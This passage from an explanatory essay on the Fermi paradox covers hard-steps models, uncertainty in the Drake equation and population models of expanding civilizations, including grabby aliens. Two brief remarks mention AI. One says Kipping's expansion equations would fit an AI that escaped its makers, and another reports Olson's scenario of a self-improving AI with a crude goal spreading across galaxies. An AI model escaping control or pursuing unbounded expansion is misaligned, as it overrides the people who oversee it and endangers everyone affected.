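| *Homo sapiens* | 8 | less than a million years ago |

Carter originally suggested the genetic code and the final development of the human brain as hard steps. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) defend a similar pair, the genetic code and symbolic language, in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*. A genetic code is useless without molecules that can read it, but the instructions for building those molecules are written in the code. The code and its reader therefore have to develop together, and errors can easily destroy a half-working system. They argue that language poses a similar problem. Their argument gives a reason to expect hard steps without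 relying on dates, but it is a conjecture and does not estimate how long either step should take.

### How long the steps would usually take

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues used the dates of up to four transitions to estimate the average wait for each, without assuming that the steps were hard. In their main four-step case, Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and will remain so for another billion years. Life appeared 3.8 billion years ago, eukaryotes 1.8 billion, sexual reproduction 1.2 billion and intelligence about now.

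They gave equal prior probability to each tenfold range of the average wait for a transition, from about the time a bacterium needs to divide up to 10¹⁰ billion years. They then calculated how likely the dates of Earth's transitions would be for each combination of average waits, given that all the transitions happened before the planet became uninhabitable. This condition corrects for the selection effect.

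The most probable average wait for each transition was close to the time it took on Earth. Much shorter waits fit the dates badly, but much longer ones, however long, fit almost as well as the most probable value, so most of the probability went to waits longer than the Earth's lifetime. The table shows the probability, before and after considering the dates, that a planet like Earth has more than a given chance of producing intelligence.

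| Transitions included | Chance above 1 in 100 | Chance above 1 in 10¹² | Chance above 1 in 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% before, 3% after | 66% before, 25% after | 94% before, 68% after |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 27% before, 0.2% after | 51% before, 6% after | 84% before, 30% after |
| Life, eukaryotes, sex, intelligence | 18% before, 0.03% after | 39% before, 1.4% after | 71% before, 11% after |

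When all four transitions are included, there is an 89 percent probability that the chance of intelligence evolving is below 1 in 10²⁴, which would probably leave us alone in the observable universe. This result depends heavily on the prior's upper limit. If no transition could have an average wait of more than a trillion years, the chance of completing all four would be at least about 3 in 100 billion. We can't tell from the dates of the transitions on Earth which limit is right.

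The more modest conclusion, that intelligence is unlikely on any one planet, is harder to avoid. The four-step model would need an upper limit as low as about 16 billion years to give even a 10 percent probability that the chance of intelligence exceeds 1 in 10. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such limits unrealistically low, because a transition that needs a rare combination of many changes could take almost any length of time. However, their main model also assumes that each transition, once possible, is equally likely at all times, and its critics reject this assumption.

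### The case for no hard steps

Mills and colleagues argue that humans took so long to appear because Earth was unsuitable for them for most of its history, an obvious explanation that they say Carter overlooked. People cannot live permanently with less than about 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about the last 400 million years. An open fire needs about 88 percent of today's level. If the window for human-like life opened 400 million years ago and will close in 1.1 billion years, we appeared only about a quarter of the way through it.

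Earlier steps may also have had to wait for the right conditions. Eukaryotes probably needed a little oxygen, which was scarce until the Great Oxidation Event more than two billion years ago, when it first became a lasting part of the atmosphere. Animals needed more, although nobody knows whether they appeared as soon as there was enough. Photosynthesis that releases oxygen, the source of that supply, may have had to wait until the seas cooled or more land formed.

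Newer evidence on eukaryotes only partly supports this. A study that dated gene duplications found that mitochondria, which use oxygen to release energy in eukaryotic cells, arose at about the time oxygen first rose substantially. But the ancestors of eukaryotes began evolving complex features roughly a billion years before oxygen became abundant, according to the University of Bristol's *Complex life developed earlier than previously thought, new study reveals*. So a lack of oxygen may have delayed the last stages of the transition without preventing the first.

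Mills and colleagues also question whether a step that seems unique must have been improbable. Other lineages may have taken it and then died out. The ancestors of plants acquired their photosynthetic machinery more than a billion years ago by taking in bacteria. Biologists long treated this as a unique event, until they found that amoebae of the genus *Paulinella* had done much the same thing within the last 140 million years. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived a billion years ago and died out, nobody would have recognized a second origin.

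The first lineage to take a step may also stop others from following, by occupying the niche or changing the planet. After photosynthesis added oxygen to the air, for example, life probably could not have started again from nonliving matter. Humans may have done something similar if they drove the Neanderthals to extinction.

These explanations weaken the argument that a step must have been hard if it happened only once, but they do not show that any of the five steps was easy. A confirmed second origin would be strong evidence that a step was not extremely hard, but the mere possibility of one is not evidence.

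### Replies to the critics

Carter had already answered the argument about oxygen. He thought the late rise probably resulted from a hard step, the origin of sexual reproduction. Sex sped up evolution, and some of the new forms of life left more carbon buried in the ground, where it could not combine with oxygen from the air. Mills and colleagues think instead that once photosynthesis had evolved, the rise may have been only a matter of time. If so, the disagreement depends on whether photosynthesis was a hard step. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, thinks it probably was, because it required cells to couple two light-gathering systems to a unique catalyst that splits water, and this combination evolved in only one group of bacteria.

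Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version of their model in which vertebrates could not reach land until oxygen was high, and intelligence could not evolve until vertebrates had reached land. The estimated waits became shorter, but there was still a probability of over 60 percent that the chance of intelligence evolving was below one in a trillion. Much of this came from the prior, which already made that 34 percent likely in their ordinary two-step model.

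Watson's own solution is to combine hard steps with delays. If the planet spends a total time D getting ready for later steps, only the rest of the window is available for waiting, so

average time left = (T − D) / (n + 1)

Watson estimates that about half a billion years passed between the start of oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the Great Oxidation Event, and at least another billion between the first eukaryotes and the changes that made large animals possible. If Earth's habitable period, T, is 5.7 billion years and humans appeared 80 percent of the way through it, the original model gives four hard steps. Including a combined delay of 1.5 billion years for these two waits reduces the number to between two and three. Watson suggests that the hard steps were the origins of photosynthesis, eukaryotes and humans.

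By the same formula, delays of 3.4 billion years would leave one hard step. If delays accounted for all of the 4.56 billion years before humans appeared, there would be no hard steps, as Mills and colleagues propose. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much of Earth's history was unavoidable delay, which geologists can investigate separately for each step.

In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a blog post updated in February 2025, Hanson grants that each known step might have been delayed until the environment was right. But he objects that Mills and colleagues don't explain why the major changes in the history of life are roughly evenly spaced, or why the gaps between them are about as long as the time Earth has left. The hard-steps model predicts both patterns on average.

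The even spacing is weaker evidence than it looks. The gaps between the five popular candidates differ by no more than a factor of about three, but under the hard-steps model four gaps would be that similar only about 10 percent of the time. The gaps may be this even partly because supporters use even spacing to choose the candidates. Watson, for example, rules out several early transitions partly because they happened too close together.

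The match with the time remaining is more puzzling, but less so if geology controls the pace of evolution. Some of the proposed delays depend on the cooling of the Earth's interior, which takes billions of years, so a delay comparable to the Sun's lifetime would not be very surprising.

### Searching other planets for oxygen

The two sides make different predictions about the atmospheres of Earth-like planets around other stars. If there are no hard steps, many older planets should have oxygen made by living things. Watson predicts that astronomers may find atmospheres like the early Earth's, when the planet had microbes but little oxygen, and will almost certainly not find oxygen-rich ones like the later Earth's. In Nautilus' *We Might Not Be So Strange* (2025), he says the answer should come this century.

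Oxygen alone would not establish that a planet has life, because sunlight and chemistry can also produce it. Finding it together with methane would be much more convincing, since the two gases react with each other and something must keep replacing them. Watson goes too far in suggesting that such a discovery might refute the hard-steps hypothesis, because eukaryotes or intelligence could still be hard even if photosynthesis was easy. Carter thought the discovery would count against five or six hard steps but fit a version with two. Failing to find oxygen would also be ambiguous, since life might be rare, or most planets might never build up oxygen for geological reasons.

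Laboratory work could also test the model. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that the origins of life and of eukaryotes will remain partly unexplained unless researchers allow for extremely rare events, so finding an easy route to either would refute that prediction. They also predict that planets around red dwarfs, which can shine for a trillion years, are much less suitable for complex life than Earth. Otherwise, the Tⁿ law would make observers there far more common than observers around stars like the Sun.

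### What the model implies about an early filter

If the hard-steps model is right, part of the filter is early, but we cannot tell how large that part is from when the steps occurred on Earth. Suppose four hard steps each took, on average, ten times as long as the habitable window. About four planets in a million would complete them in time, which accounts for only about five of the roughly twenty powers of ten in Hanson's filter. To account for all twenty, each average wait would have to be about 45,000 times the window, or about 240 trillion years. The expected spacing of the steps on planets that completed them in time would be the same in both cases.

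Hanson doubts that any hard steps still lie ahead. If humanity becomes a visibly expanding civilization, he expects this to take much less than a million years, far less than the usual gap between hard steps. He thinks the remaining obstacles are either short delays or what he calls "try-once" steps, which allow only one attempt.

If the hard-steps model is wrong, we lose the main argument for an early filter based on the timing of evolution on Earth, but the filter remains. Mills and colleagues write that the Great Filter depends on the model, but Hanson starts from the absence of visible alien civilizations, and his limit on visible expansion would hold even if every step in Earth's history had been easy. Something else would then have to explain that absence. The filter could still be early, since Earth's size, composition or distance from the Sun might be rare, and Mills and colleagues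 acknowledge that nobody knows how typical those conditions are.

They also suggest that Earth-like planets that are old enough may commonly produce detectable technology. Hanson points out that this would leave nearly all of the filter between our present stage and visible expansion. Either there is an enormous try-once step in between, or visible expansion is impossible.

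## Uncertainty in the Drake equation and whether it dissolves the paradox

Earth's record leaves the chances of life and intelligence arising uncertain by many powers of ten. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* argues that an empty sky is unsurprising once this uncertainty is taken into account. In this view, the paradox comes from putting a single best guess for each factor into the Drake equation, which treats unknown numbers as certain.

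### Nine factors of one tenth

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord begin with a made-up example in which the chance that a star produces a civilization is the product of nine factors, each with a best guess of 0.1. That makes the chance one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilizations. The chance that it has none is e^(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. An empty galaxy would be a real paradox for anyone who trusted these guesses.

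Now suppose we know only that each factor lies somewhere between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. Each factor still averages 0.1, and the average number of civilizations is still 100. But when the three authors simulated this case, drawing all nine factors at random each time, 21 percent of the galaxies had no civilizations.

This happens because a factor can be at most twice its average but can easily be ten times smaller. With nine factors, there is a 61 percent chance that at least one is less than a fifth of its average. The expected number of civilizations can therefore be as high as 51,200 or far below one. A few draws with very many civilizations raise the average to 100, but half of all draws give fewer than about nine.

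If the expected number of civilizations in the galaxy is N, the chance that the galaxy is empty is e^(−N). When N is uncertain, the right way to estimate that chance is to calculate e^(−N) for every possible N and then average the results. Putting the average N into the formula instead gives too little weight to small values of N.

Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* illustrates the point with a coin flip. Suppose God made 10 billion alien civilizations if the coin came up heads and none if tails. The average is 5 billion, but seeing nobody would only mean that the coin had come up tails.

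### Sampling the published estimates

Published estimates of N, the number of detectable civilizations in the Galaxy, range from 0.0003 to 100 million, and 64 percent of them are above 100. For their first real test, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord split these estimates into their factors, picked a published value for each factor at random, multiplied these values, and repeated this many times.

The mean of N was 53 million civilizations and the median was 100, but N was below one in 30 percent of cases. The paper treats that 30 percent as the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy. In 10 percent of cases N was below 10⁻¹⁰, low enough that we would be alone in the observable universe.

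The result for the Galaxy is more solid than the result for the universe. In a check of how much the results depend on which estimates are in the collection, the figure for the Galaxy stayed between 27 and 52 percent, while the figure for the universe ranged from 0.2 to 20 percent. The universe figure therefore depends on a few very low estimates, some of which are poor evidence. One, from Tipler's 1980 paper, combines several factors and relies on the absence of alien probes, so it already assumes the observation that the exercise is meant to predict.

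### A distribution for each factor

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses its own distribution for each factor in its main result. Most are log-uniform, so each order of magnitude in the range is equally likely.

| Factor | Range or distribution |
|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
| Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Suitable planets per system | 0.1 to 1 |
| Share of suitable planets with life | Calculated from a very uncertain rate |
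| Share of those that develop intelligence | 0.001 to 1 |
| Share of those that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| Years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

For the share of planets with life, the paper adapts Spiegel and Turner's formula. The rate λ is now per unit volume of suitable material, so it is multiplied by the volume V as well as the time t:

share with life = 1 − e^(−λVt)

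The time available for life to start is uncertain by about three powers of ten, because life might be able to start only during a brief geological episode or at any point in a planet's habitable history. The volume in which it could start is uncertain by at least twenty powers of ten, because the chemistry might work throughout a deep body of water or only in thin films near hot rock.

The rate is by far the most uncertain. The paper's upper limit, which is extremely generous, is the rate at which bacteria divide. The lower end is based on how proteins fold. Proteins are chains that must fold into particular shapes, and a moderately large one would need more than 10²⁰⁰ times the age of the universe to find its shape by trying possibilities at random. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has favored those that do, but evolution could not have helped before there was life. If the first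 living system needed a lucky arrangement of many parts, a modest change in the number of parts would change the waiting time enormously.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" concludes that λVt, the expected number of origins of life per planet, is uncertain by at least 200 powers of ten. It models λVt as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centered on one, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. Under this model, life very likely arises on nearly every planet or almost none. I calculate only about a 2 percent chance that the share of planets with life lies between 1 and 99 percent.

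The simulation gave a mean of 27 million civilizations in the Galaxy but a median of 0.32. It also gave a 52 percent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Lumina, a company that makes modeling software, rebuilt the model and got 48 percent for the Galaxy. Different units probably explain the gap. The spread that Lumina reports for the rate of life's origin fits a standard deviation of 50 in natural logarithms, which is only about 22 powers of ten.

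### What an empty sky changes

These are probabilities before anyone looks at the sky. The paper then updates them on four versions of what astronomers have failed to find.

| Observation | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe | Median share of planets with life | Median detectable lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 52% | 38% | 0.64 | 1 million years |
| No civilization among 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% | 0.09 | 860,000 years |
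| None within 59 light-years | 57% | 42% | 3 in a million | 450,000 years |
| No galaxy-wide civilization in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 900,000 years |
| No settlers have reached us | 99.6% | 85% | 3 × 10⁻³⁸ | 1 million years |

Searching 1,000 stars and finding no civilizations changes little, because such a search would usually find none even in a galaxy with many. If the Galaxy's 300 billion stars had 100 million civilizations among them, a random sample of 1,000 stars would still contain none 72 percent of the time. The row for 100,000 galaxies assumes a 50 percent chance that civilizations can spread across a galaxy at all and, if they can, a 1 percent chance that any given civilization does.

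The last row is less reliable than the others. The formula printed in the paper gives at least a two-thirds chance of seeing no settlers, no matter how many civilizations arise, so it could not raise 52 percent above about 62 percent. Lumina could not reproduce this row either. A result close to 99.6 percent follows if every civilization settles the whole Galaxy permanently, but that is a strong assumption, as the simulations of dying settlements described earlier show.

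We might also be unable to recognize settlers. If there were a 10 percent chance of that, a crowded galaxy would look empty at least 10 percent of the time, and the 99.6 percent would fall to roughly 90 percent.

In every row, the share of planets with life falls much further than the lifetime of civilizations, because our estimate of the factor we know least about can shift the most. Suppose an early factor could lie anywhere from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1 and a late one anywhere from 10⁻⁸ to 1, with each power of ten equally likely. If we then learn that their product is below 10⁻²⁰, the median of the early factor falls a hundred-million-fold, from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁸, while the median of the late factor falls by only about a fifth.

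Sandberg, Drexler and Ord conclude that the silence is mainly evidence that life is rare, and only very weak evidence that humanity will soon go extinct. They note that this conclusion could change if the uncertainty about the early steps spanned less than seven powers of ten, or if the share of civilizations that become detectable were radically uncertain.

That second condition matters a great deal for the Great Filter. In the paper's model, the two late factors together can vary by at most ten orders of magnitude, because the model assumes that at least one civilization in 100 becomes detectable and that those that do stay detectable for at least a century. Neither factor covers the chance that a civilization expands visibly. Someone who thinks that an unknown barrier might stop practically every civilization, and every AI, should give that chance a very wide range too. The silence would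 then lower their estimates for both the early and the late steps. The paper's reassurance about the future therefore depends partly on the limited range it gives the late steps.

### How much depends on the origin of life

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" says that uncertainty about the origin of life is enough to produce its result. With every other factor set to its most optimistic published value, the chance that we are alone is still 41 percent for the Galaxy and 32 percent for the observable universe.

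The possibility that we are alone in the observable universe also depends on that uncertainty. Even if all the other factors took the lowest values in the paper's ranges, N would be 10⁻⁵ times the share of planets with life, so it would fall below 10⁻¹⁰ only if that share were less than one in 100,000. Assuming a share between 1 and 100 percent, perhaps because life started early on Earth, therefore rules out in advance that we are alone in the observable universe.

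The result for the Galaxy is more robust. Lumina kept the other factors the same and tried much milder assumptions about life, and none of them made an empty galaxy very surprising. If life starts on every suitable planet, the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy is still 10 percent. If it starts on 16 percent of them, the chance is 17 percent. If the share is uncertain but averages about 9 percent, the chance is 23 percent.

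There are reasons to doubt a range of 200 powers of ten. Random protein folding is a questionable guide to the lower end, because early chemistry may have had catalysts that made the search far from random. Life also needs only one route, so if chemists thought of another way it might have begun, the estimated chance of life should rise. A method that widens the range for every new unknown can lower that estimate instead, because the share of planets with life cannot exceed one, so a wider range adds much more at the bottom than at the top.

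However, readers can accept the main point without accepting the full range. The table uses the paper's factors and changes only the standard deviation of the rate at which life starts. All results except the paper's own figure are approximate.

| Standard deviation, in powers of ten | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 (the paper's value) | 38% |
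| 100 | 45% |

A standard deviation of 10 still leaves a one in ten chance, and events with that probability happen often. The paradox would return for the whole observable universe only if we knew the rate at which life arises to within a few powers of ten. We can't learn this from the geological record, because life's early start on Earth fits extremely low rates nearly as well as moderately low ones.

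### Uncertainty about a rate and variation between planets

"A 16 percent chance of life" can mean that 16 percent of suitable planets have life, in which case a large galaxy is certain to contain plenty. It can also mean a 16 percent chance that nearly all suitable planets have life and an 84 percent chance that nearly none do, in which case the Galaxy is probably lifeless apart from us. Any single planet has the same chance of life in both cases. Lumina points out that one version of the paper's model is close to the second.

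The difference shows up when we add more planets. After a reader asked Lumina about a cluster of 2,000 galaxies, one of the company's modelers reran the calculation with 2,000 times as many stars. When the modeler assumed that life starts on every suitable planet, the chance that we are alone fell from 10 percent to 0.05 percent. With the bell curve for the rate of life's origin, it fell only from 48 percent to 38 percent, because more planets help little if the laws of chemistry make life almost impossible on all of them.

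The paper's argument therefore holds only if most of the uncertainty is about something that planets share. That is a reasonable assumption for the rate λ, which depends on chemistry that works the same way everywhere, but less so for the volume and the time, which could differ greatly from one planet to the next. If they do, the most favorable planets will produce most of the life, and the average planet will be a poor guide to how much there is. But those two quantities account for only about 23 of the 200 powers of ten, so treating their uncertainty as variation between planets would not remove the long tail.

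### What was dissolved

A commenter on Lumina's article complained that the paper only restates the obvious possibility that some of the usual guesses are far too high. He imagined someone too lazy to judge between the optimists and the pessimists. This person gives each side a 50 percent chance of being right, concludes that there is a 50 percent chance we are alone, and declares the paradox dissolved.

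This is a little unfair, because the calculation corrects a common mistake, which was to treat a high average as a confident prediction. As another commenter put it, the absence of aliens used to look like the result of hundreds of coin flips in a row, and now looks like the result of one. That leaves much less to explain and removes a reason to believe in cosmic zoos or universal self-destruction, which have little independent support.

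But the complaint is correct that the paper does not explain why there are no aliens, if there are none. A third commenter distinguished the question of why we see nobody when we expected thousands of civilizations, which the paper answers, from the question of why nobody is there. Hanson was asking something closer to the second question, and his limit on visible expansion never depended on a best guess for each factor. If life is so rare that we are alone, there is still a Great Filter, and the origin of life is most of it.

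The calculation also draws no conclusion from our own existence, which the self-indication assumption would count as evidence against an empty universe.

### Crowded or nearly empty

Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, reach a similar split with a different argument. (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.) They start from a thought experiment by the physicist Edwin Jaynes, in which someone pours an unknown chemical into a row of beakers of water. The chemical will probably dissolve in nearly all of them or in almost none. For it to dissolve in about half, conditions in the beakers would have to be so close to the threshold for dissolving that the small differences between them decide the outcome. Kipping and Lewis likewise expect life, and technology, to arise on nearly all similar planets or on almost none.

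They then derive this from births and deaths. Imagine a fixed number of "seats", such as stars, each of which can hold one civilization. Civilizations arise in empty seats at one rate and die in occupied seats at another. When births and deaths balance, the occupied share F depends only on r, the birth rate divided by the death rate:

F = r / (1 + r)

| Birth rate divided by death rate | Share of seats occupied |
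|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% |

For the share to be between 1 and 99 percent, r must lie within a band of about four powers of ten. If r could be anywhere from 10⁻²⁰ to 10²⁰, with each power of ten equally likely, it would have only a 10 percent chance of falling in that band.

Kipping and Lewis rule out a crowded universe because astronomers have found no other technology and because Earth had none for nearly all of its history. That leaves a nearly empty universe or one in the narrow range between empty and crowded. A survey of 10,000 stars has a good chance of success only if well over one star in 10,000 is occupied, so optimists have to hope that r is neither much below that fraction nor much above one.

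The argument is weaker than the phrase "nearly empty" suggests. A galaxy where one star in 10,000 had a civilization could be called nearly empty, but ours would then contain 10 million civilizations. The Fermi paradox depends on whether r is above or below about 10⁻¹¹, the point at which a galaxy of 100 billion stars would have one civilization on average. If r can range from 10⁻²⁰ to 1, the chance that it is above that point is 55 percent. If it can go as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the chance is 11 percent. Kipping and Lewis say that no sensible lower limit exists, but without one the answer depends on which range is chosen. They mention an estimate of 10⁻⁷⁷ for the chance of proteins forming spontaneously from amino acids, which may be no better a guide to early chemistry than random protein folding.

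The physicist Max Tegmark's argument has the same weakness. According to *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, he treated every power of ten as equally likely for the average distance between civilizations. Only six powers of ten separate the radius of the Galaxy from that of the observable universe, and infinitely many lie beyond, so he concluded that our nearest neighbors are probably outside the observable universe. Setting no upper limit on the distance almost guaranteed that conclusion.

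Readers of Centauri Dreams' *The Odds on an Empty Cosmos* (2024) objected to the beaker analogy. One pointed out that the result depends on which planets we count as similar, since we could keep narrowing the description of an Earth-like planet until all of them had life. Another doubted that technology, which depends on how societies develop, follows from its conditions as predictably as a chemical dissolves. These objections make a middling share of planets more plausible, but we still can't tell from them whether the true share is one in a thousand or one in 10³⁰.

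Kipping and Lewis consider two ways their pessimism about other civilizations could be wrong. The Galaxy might not have reached a balance yet because a civilization is settling it now. But settlement would take less than about a billion years, so we would have to be living in an unusual interval. Or most of the universe might already be full, and we might have arisen in a region that settlers have not reached. They add that their pessimism does not extend to simple life, which could be on nearly every suitable planet without contradicting anything astronomers have seen.

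Their formula suits civilizations that arise separately, because it makes the rate at which new ones appear depend only on the number of empty sites. When settlers found new colonies, that rate also depends on the number of occupied sites. In Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues' settlement model, the occupied share is then zero if settlements die before they can replace themselves, and 99 percent if they last 100 times as long as they need to replace themselves. The range between a nearly empty galaxy and a nearly full one shrinks from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of 100, so a half-filled galaxy is even less likely if civilizations expand.

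## Population models of expanding civilizations, including grabby aliens

If civilizations can travel between galaxies, a single one could determine what happens in millions of galaxies where no other evolved. Counting civilizations doesn't capture this effect, so several researchers have modeled their expansion roughly as epidemiologists model an outbreak, using the rate at which new civilizations appear and the speed at which they spread.

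### The simplest model

Kipping published the simplest version in June 2026. It has three inputs: the rate λ at which an average galaxy produces expanders, the speed u at which they spread, and the earliest date one could have started. Once an expander reaches a galaxy, no observers like us can evolve there. Kipping doesn't specify what spreads. His main example is self-replicating probes, but the equations would apply equally well to an AI that had escaped its makers.

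Take a galaxy at random and ask whether anything has reached it yet. An expander that started long ago could have come from far away, while one that started recently must have begun nearby. Adding up the volumes within reach for every possible starting date, with an allowance for the expansion of the universe, gives the average number of expanders that should have arrived by now. That number is proportional to λ, so call it kλ, where k depends on the speed and the earliest start. If expanders arise independently, the chance that none has arrived is e^(−kλ), and the share of galaxies already filled is

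f = 1 − e^(−kλ)

Half the universe is full when kλ is about 0.69. The table shows how few expanders that takes.

| Speed | Earliest start, after the Big Bang | Galaxies per expander in a half-filled universe | Stars per expander |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 7.3 billion years | 240,000 | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10% of light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 million | 10¹⁷ |
| Close to light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 billion | 10²⁰ |

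Kipping's cautious starting date allows 2.8 billion years for the oldest well-dated rocky planets to form and another 4.5 billion for evolution to take as long as it did on Earth. His earlier date leaves out the 2.8 billion years. He defends the earlier date by doubting that astronomers have found the oldest rocky planets or that evolution was faster on Earth than anywhere else. The choice of date changes the answer by only a factor of about four. Speed matters more, because the volume within reach grows with the cube of speed, so expanders that travel ten times as fast can be a thousand times rarer.

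Raising λ tenfold from the value that fills half of all galaxies would fill 99.9 percent of them, while cutting it tenfold would leave only 7 percent filled. Since λ is uncertain by many powers of ten, a roughly half-filled universe would be a coincidence, unless our own existence makes one more likely.

Kipping thinks our existence may do that, depending on the rule for counting observers. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), merely finding ourselves in an unfilled region says little about f. Even a universe that is 99.999 percent full has some empty pockets, and everyone like us would be in one. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), universes with more observers like us get more weight. If civilizations like ours arise in proportion to λ, the number of them around today is proportional to

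λ × e^(−kλ)

The first factor gives more weight to universes where civilizations arise often, and the second gives less weight to universes that expanders have already filled. The product is largest at kλ = 1, where f is about 63 percent.

That figure depends on the prior chosen for λ. If every order of magnitude of λ was equally likely beforehand, the same weighting makes every value of f between 0 and 100 percent equally likely. The argument counts heavily against a universe with almost no expanders, but only for someone who accepts SIA and believes that whatever makes civilizations common also makes expanders common. Kipping himself warns that the calculation treats the present date as given and doesn't explain why we don't live earlier or later.

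### Olson's bubbles

Kipping credits the physicist S. Jay Olson with the first calculation of this kind. Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, noticed that civilizations expanding from random points fill space much as steam bubbles fill boiling water. Olson adapted a formula physicists already had for similar bubbles in the early universe. Kipping's model is a simplified version of Olson's.

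Olson included a delay between when the first probes arrive and when their engineering becomes visible. If the probes are fast and the delay is long, the visible change can spread faster than light, although no probe travels that fast, and nobody outside can see it coming. He also modeled expanders turning 1 to 5 percent of the universe's matter into radiation, which would slow the universe's expansion very slightly.

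He expected most such expansion to be deliberate, but listed an AI accident as another possible cause. Someone might switch on a self-improving AI with a crude goal, such as maximizing performance, and that goal might give it no reason to stop at the edge of its planet or galaxy. The model works best when nearly all civilizations stay at home, because those that expand are then far enough apart to grow very large before they meet.

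In a second paper, *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, Olson (2015) used humanity's date of arrival to estimate how often expanders arise. If they arose very often, the universe would have filled long ago and we would be improbably late. He worked through 81 scenarios, with expansion speeds from 10 to 90 percent of light speed, three histories of how often life appears, and three assumptions about whether humanity arrived at an average time or later. In nearly all of them, astronomers would have to look at least 250 million light-years away, and often much farther, to expect to see one civilization that fills its galaxy. When civilizations expanded at 90 percent of light speed, the average number visible was below one however far astronomers looked.

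The failure to find a full galaxy among 100,000 nearby ones is therefore unsurprising in most of these scenarios. If a survey of limited range did find one, Olson would expect a cluster of them, filled by a civilization that had spread from farther away. *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (Olson 2018) used simpler equations and reached a similar result, that we might see no full galaxies beyond the Milky Way even if expanders already hold a substantial share of the universe.

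### The grabby aliens model

Hanson and colleagues simplified Olson's approach and added the hard-steps model of evolution. Their grabby civilizations satisfy four assumptions:

1. They all expand at the same speed.
2. They clearly change the appearance of the space they hold.
3. Their rate of appearance follows a power law in time, except that none arises inside space that another already holds.
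4. They do not die out unless other grabby civilizations displace them.

Hanson and colleagues defend these strong assumptions mainly by appealing to selection. On Earth, species and cultures have tended to spread into empty territory when they could, regardless of what individuals wanted, and an uncoordinated process rarely stops everywhere at once.

Three numbers then determine the whole pattern, and each has its own piece of evidence.

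| Unknown | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Power n, which sets how steeply the chance of a grabby civilization rises with time | Timing of events in Earth's history | 6, plausibly 3 to 12 |
| Timescale on which grabby civilizations appear | Humanity's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang | Known to within a factor of about two |
| Speed of expansion | No visible alien territory in the sky | More than half of light speed |

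Hanson and colleagues treat today's date as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilizations begin. They suppose that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby within about ten million years, which is a short time in cosmic history, and they see no reason to think that our time and place would be unusual for such a start. They argue that today's date counts even if our descendants never expand, just as you can estimate a strange planet's gravity from how high you could jump without actually jumping.

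The grabby aliens simulation places possible starting points at random in a block of space, with dates that follow the power law. It then works forward from the earliest and deletes every point that falls inside territory another civilization has already taken. The remaining points are the grabby civilizations. Halving the expansion speed only halves the distances between them, and changing the timescale only stretches or shrinks the whole pattern, so a few runs for each power cover every speed and timescale.

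### Why humans look early

The argument for grabby civilizations starts from the puzzle that we seem to have appeared early in the universe's history. About 95 percent of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them 2,000 times longer, and only about 8 percent of interstellar gas has turned into stars so far. If planets around small stars can support complex life, most of the time in which civilizations could evolve is still to come.

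Hard steps greatly increase the imbalance. If there are six hard steps, the Tⁿ law, which Mills and colleagues dispute, implies that a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is a million times as likely to produce a civilization. Hanson and colleagues combined this law with estimates of when stars form and how long their planets last to work out where today falls among the dates when advanced life would appear if no other civilization prevented it.

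| Hard steps on a planet | Longest time a planet stays habitable | Share of advanced life that appears by today |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 billion years | Under 11% |
| 3 | 15 billion years | Under 10% |
| 2 | 20 billion years | Under 8% to 12%, depending on how much small stars count |
| More than 1.5 | Over a trillion years | Under 1% |

The assumptions in the first three rows are deliberately chosen to count against small stars, yet we are still among the earliest tenth or so. Giving larger stars much more weight did not remove the puzzle of why we are so early when planets could last a very long time. The puzzle goes away only if we rule out nearly all long-lived stars, or assume both very few hard steps and fairly short-lived planets.

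Expanding civilizations could also explain why we seem to have arrived so early. If grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, they will prevent others from evolving around small stars trillions of years from now. Every civilization that evolves independently must then do so before the universe fills, which makes our date ordinary. The future takeover removes the later civilizations that made our date look strange, but it doesn't cause us to arrive when we did. Hanson and colleagues favor this explanation because it works even if life can arise in places unlike Earth, such as worlds covered by ocean.

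### Why fast expanders are rarely visible before they arrive

If grabby civilizations hold much of the universe and look different from ordinary galaxies, we might expect to see one. Hanson and colleagues find that the visible ones would usually look far larger in the sky than the full Moon, so they would be hard to miss. They explain why we see none by the selection effect already described for fast-moving AIs, in which most expanders close enough to see would have reached here before humans appeared.

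A small extension of Kipping's formula shows how strong this effect is. Light travels c/u times as far as an expander in the same period, so it reaches us from (c/u)³ times as large a volume. If a share f of all galaxies is full, the chance that observers in a galaxy that isn't full see no expander anywhere is

(1 − f)^((c/u)³ − 1)

This assumes that engineering becomes visible as soon as the front arrives.

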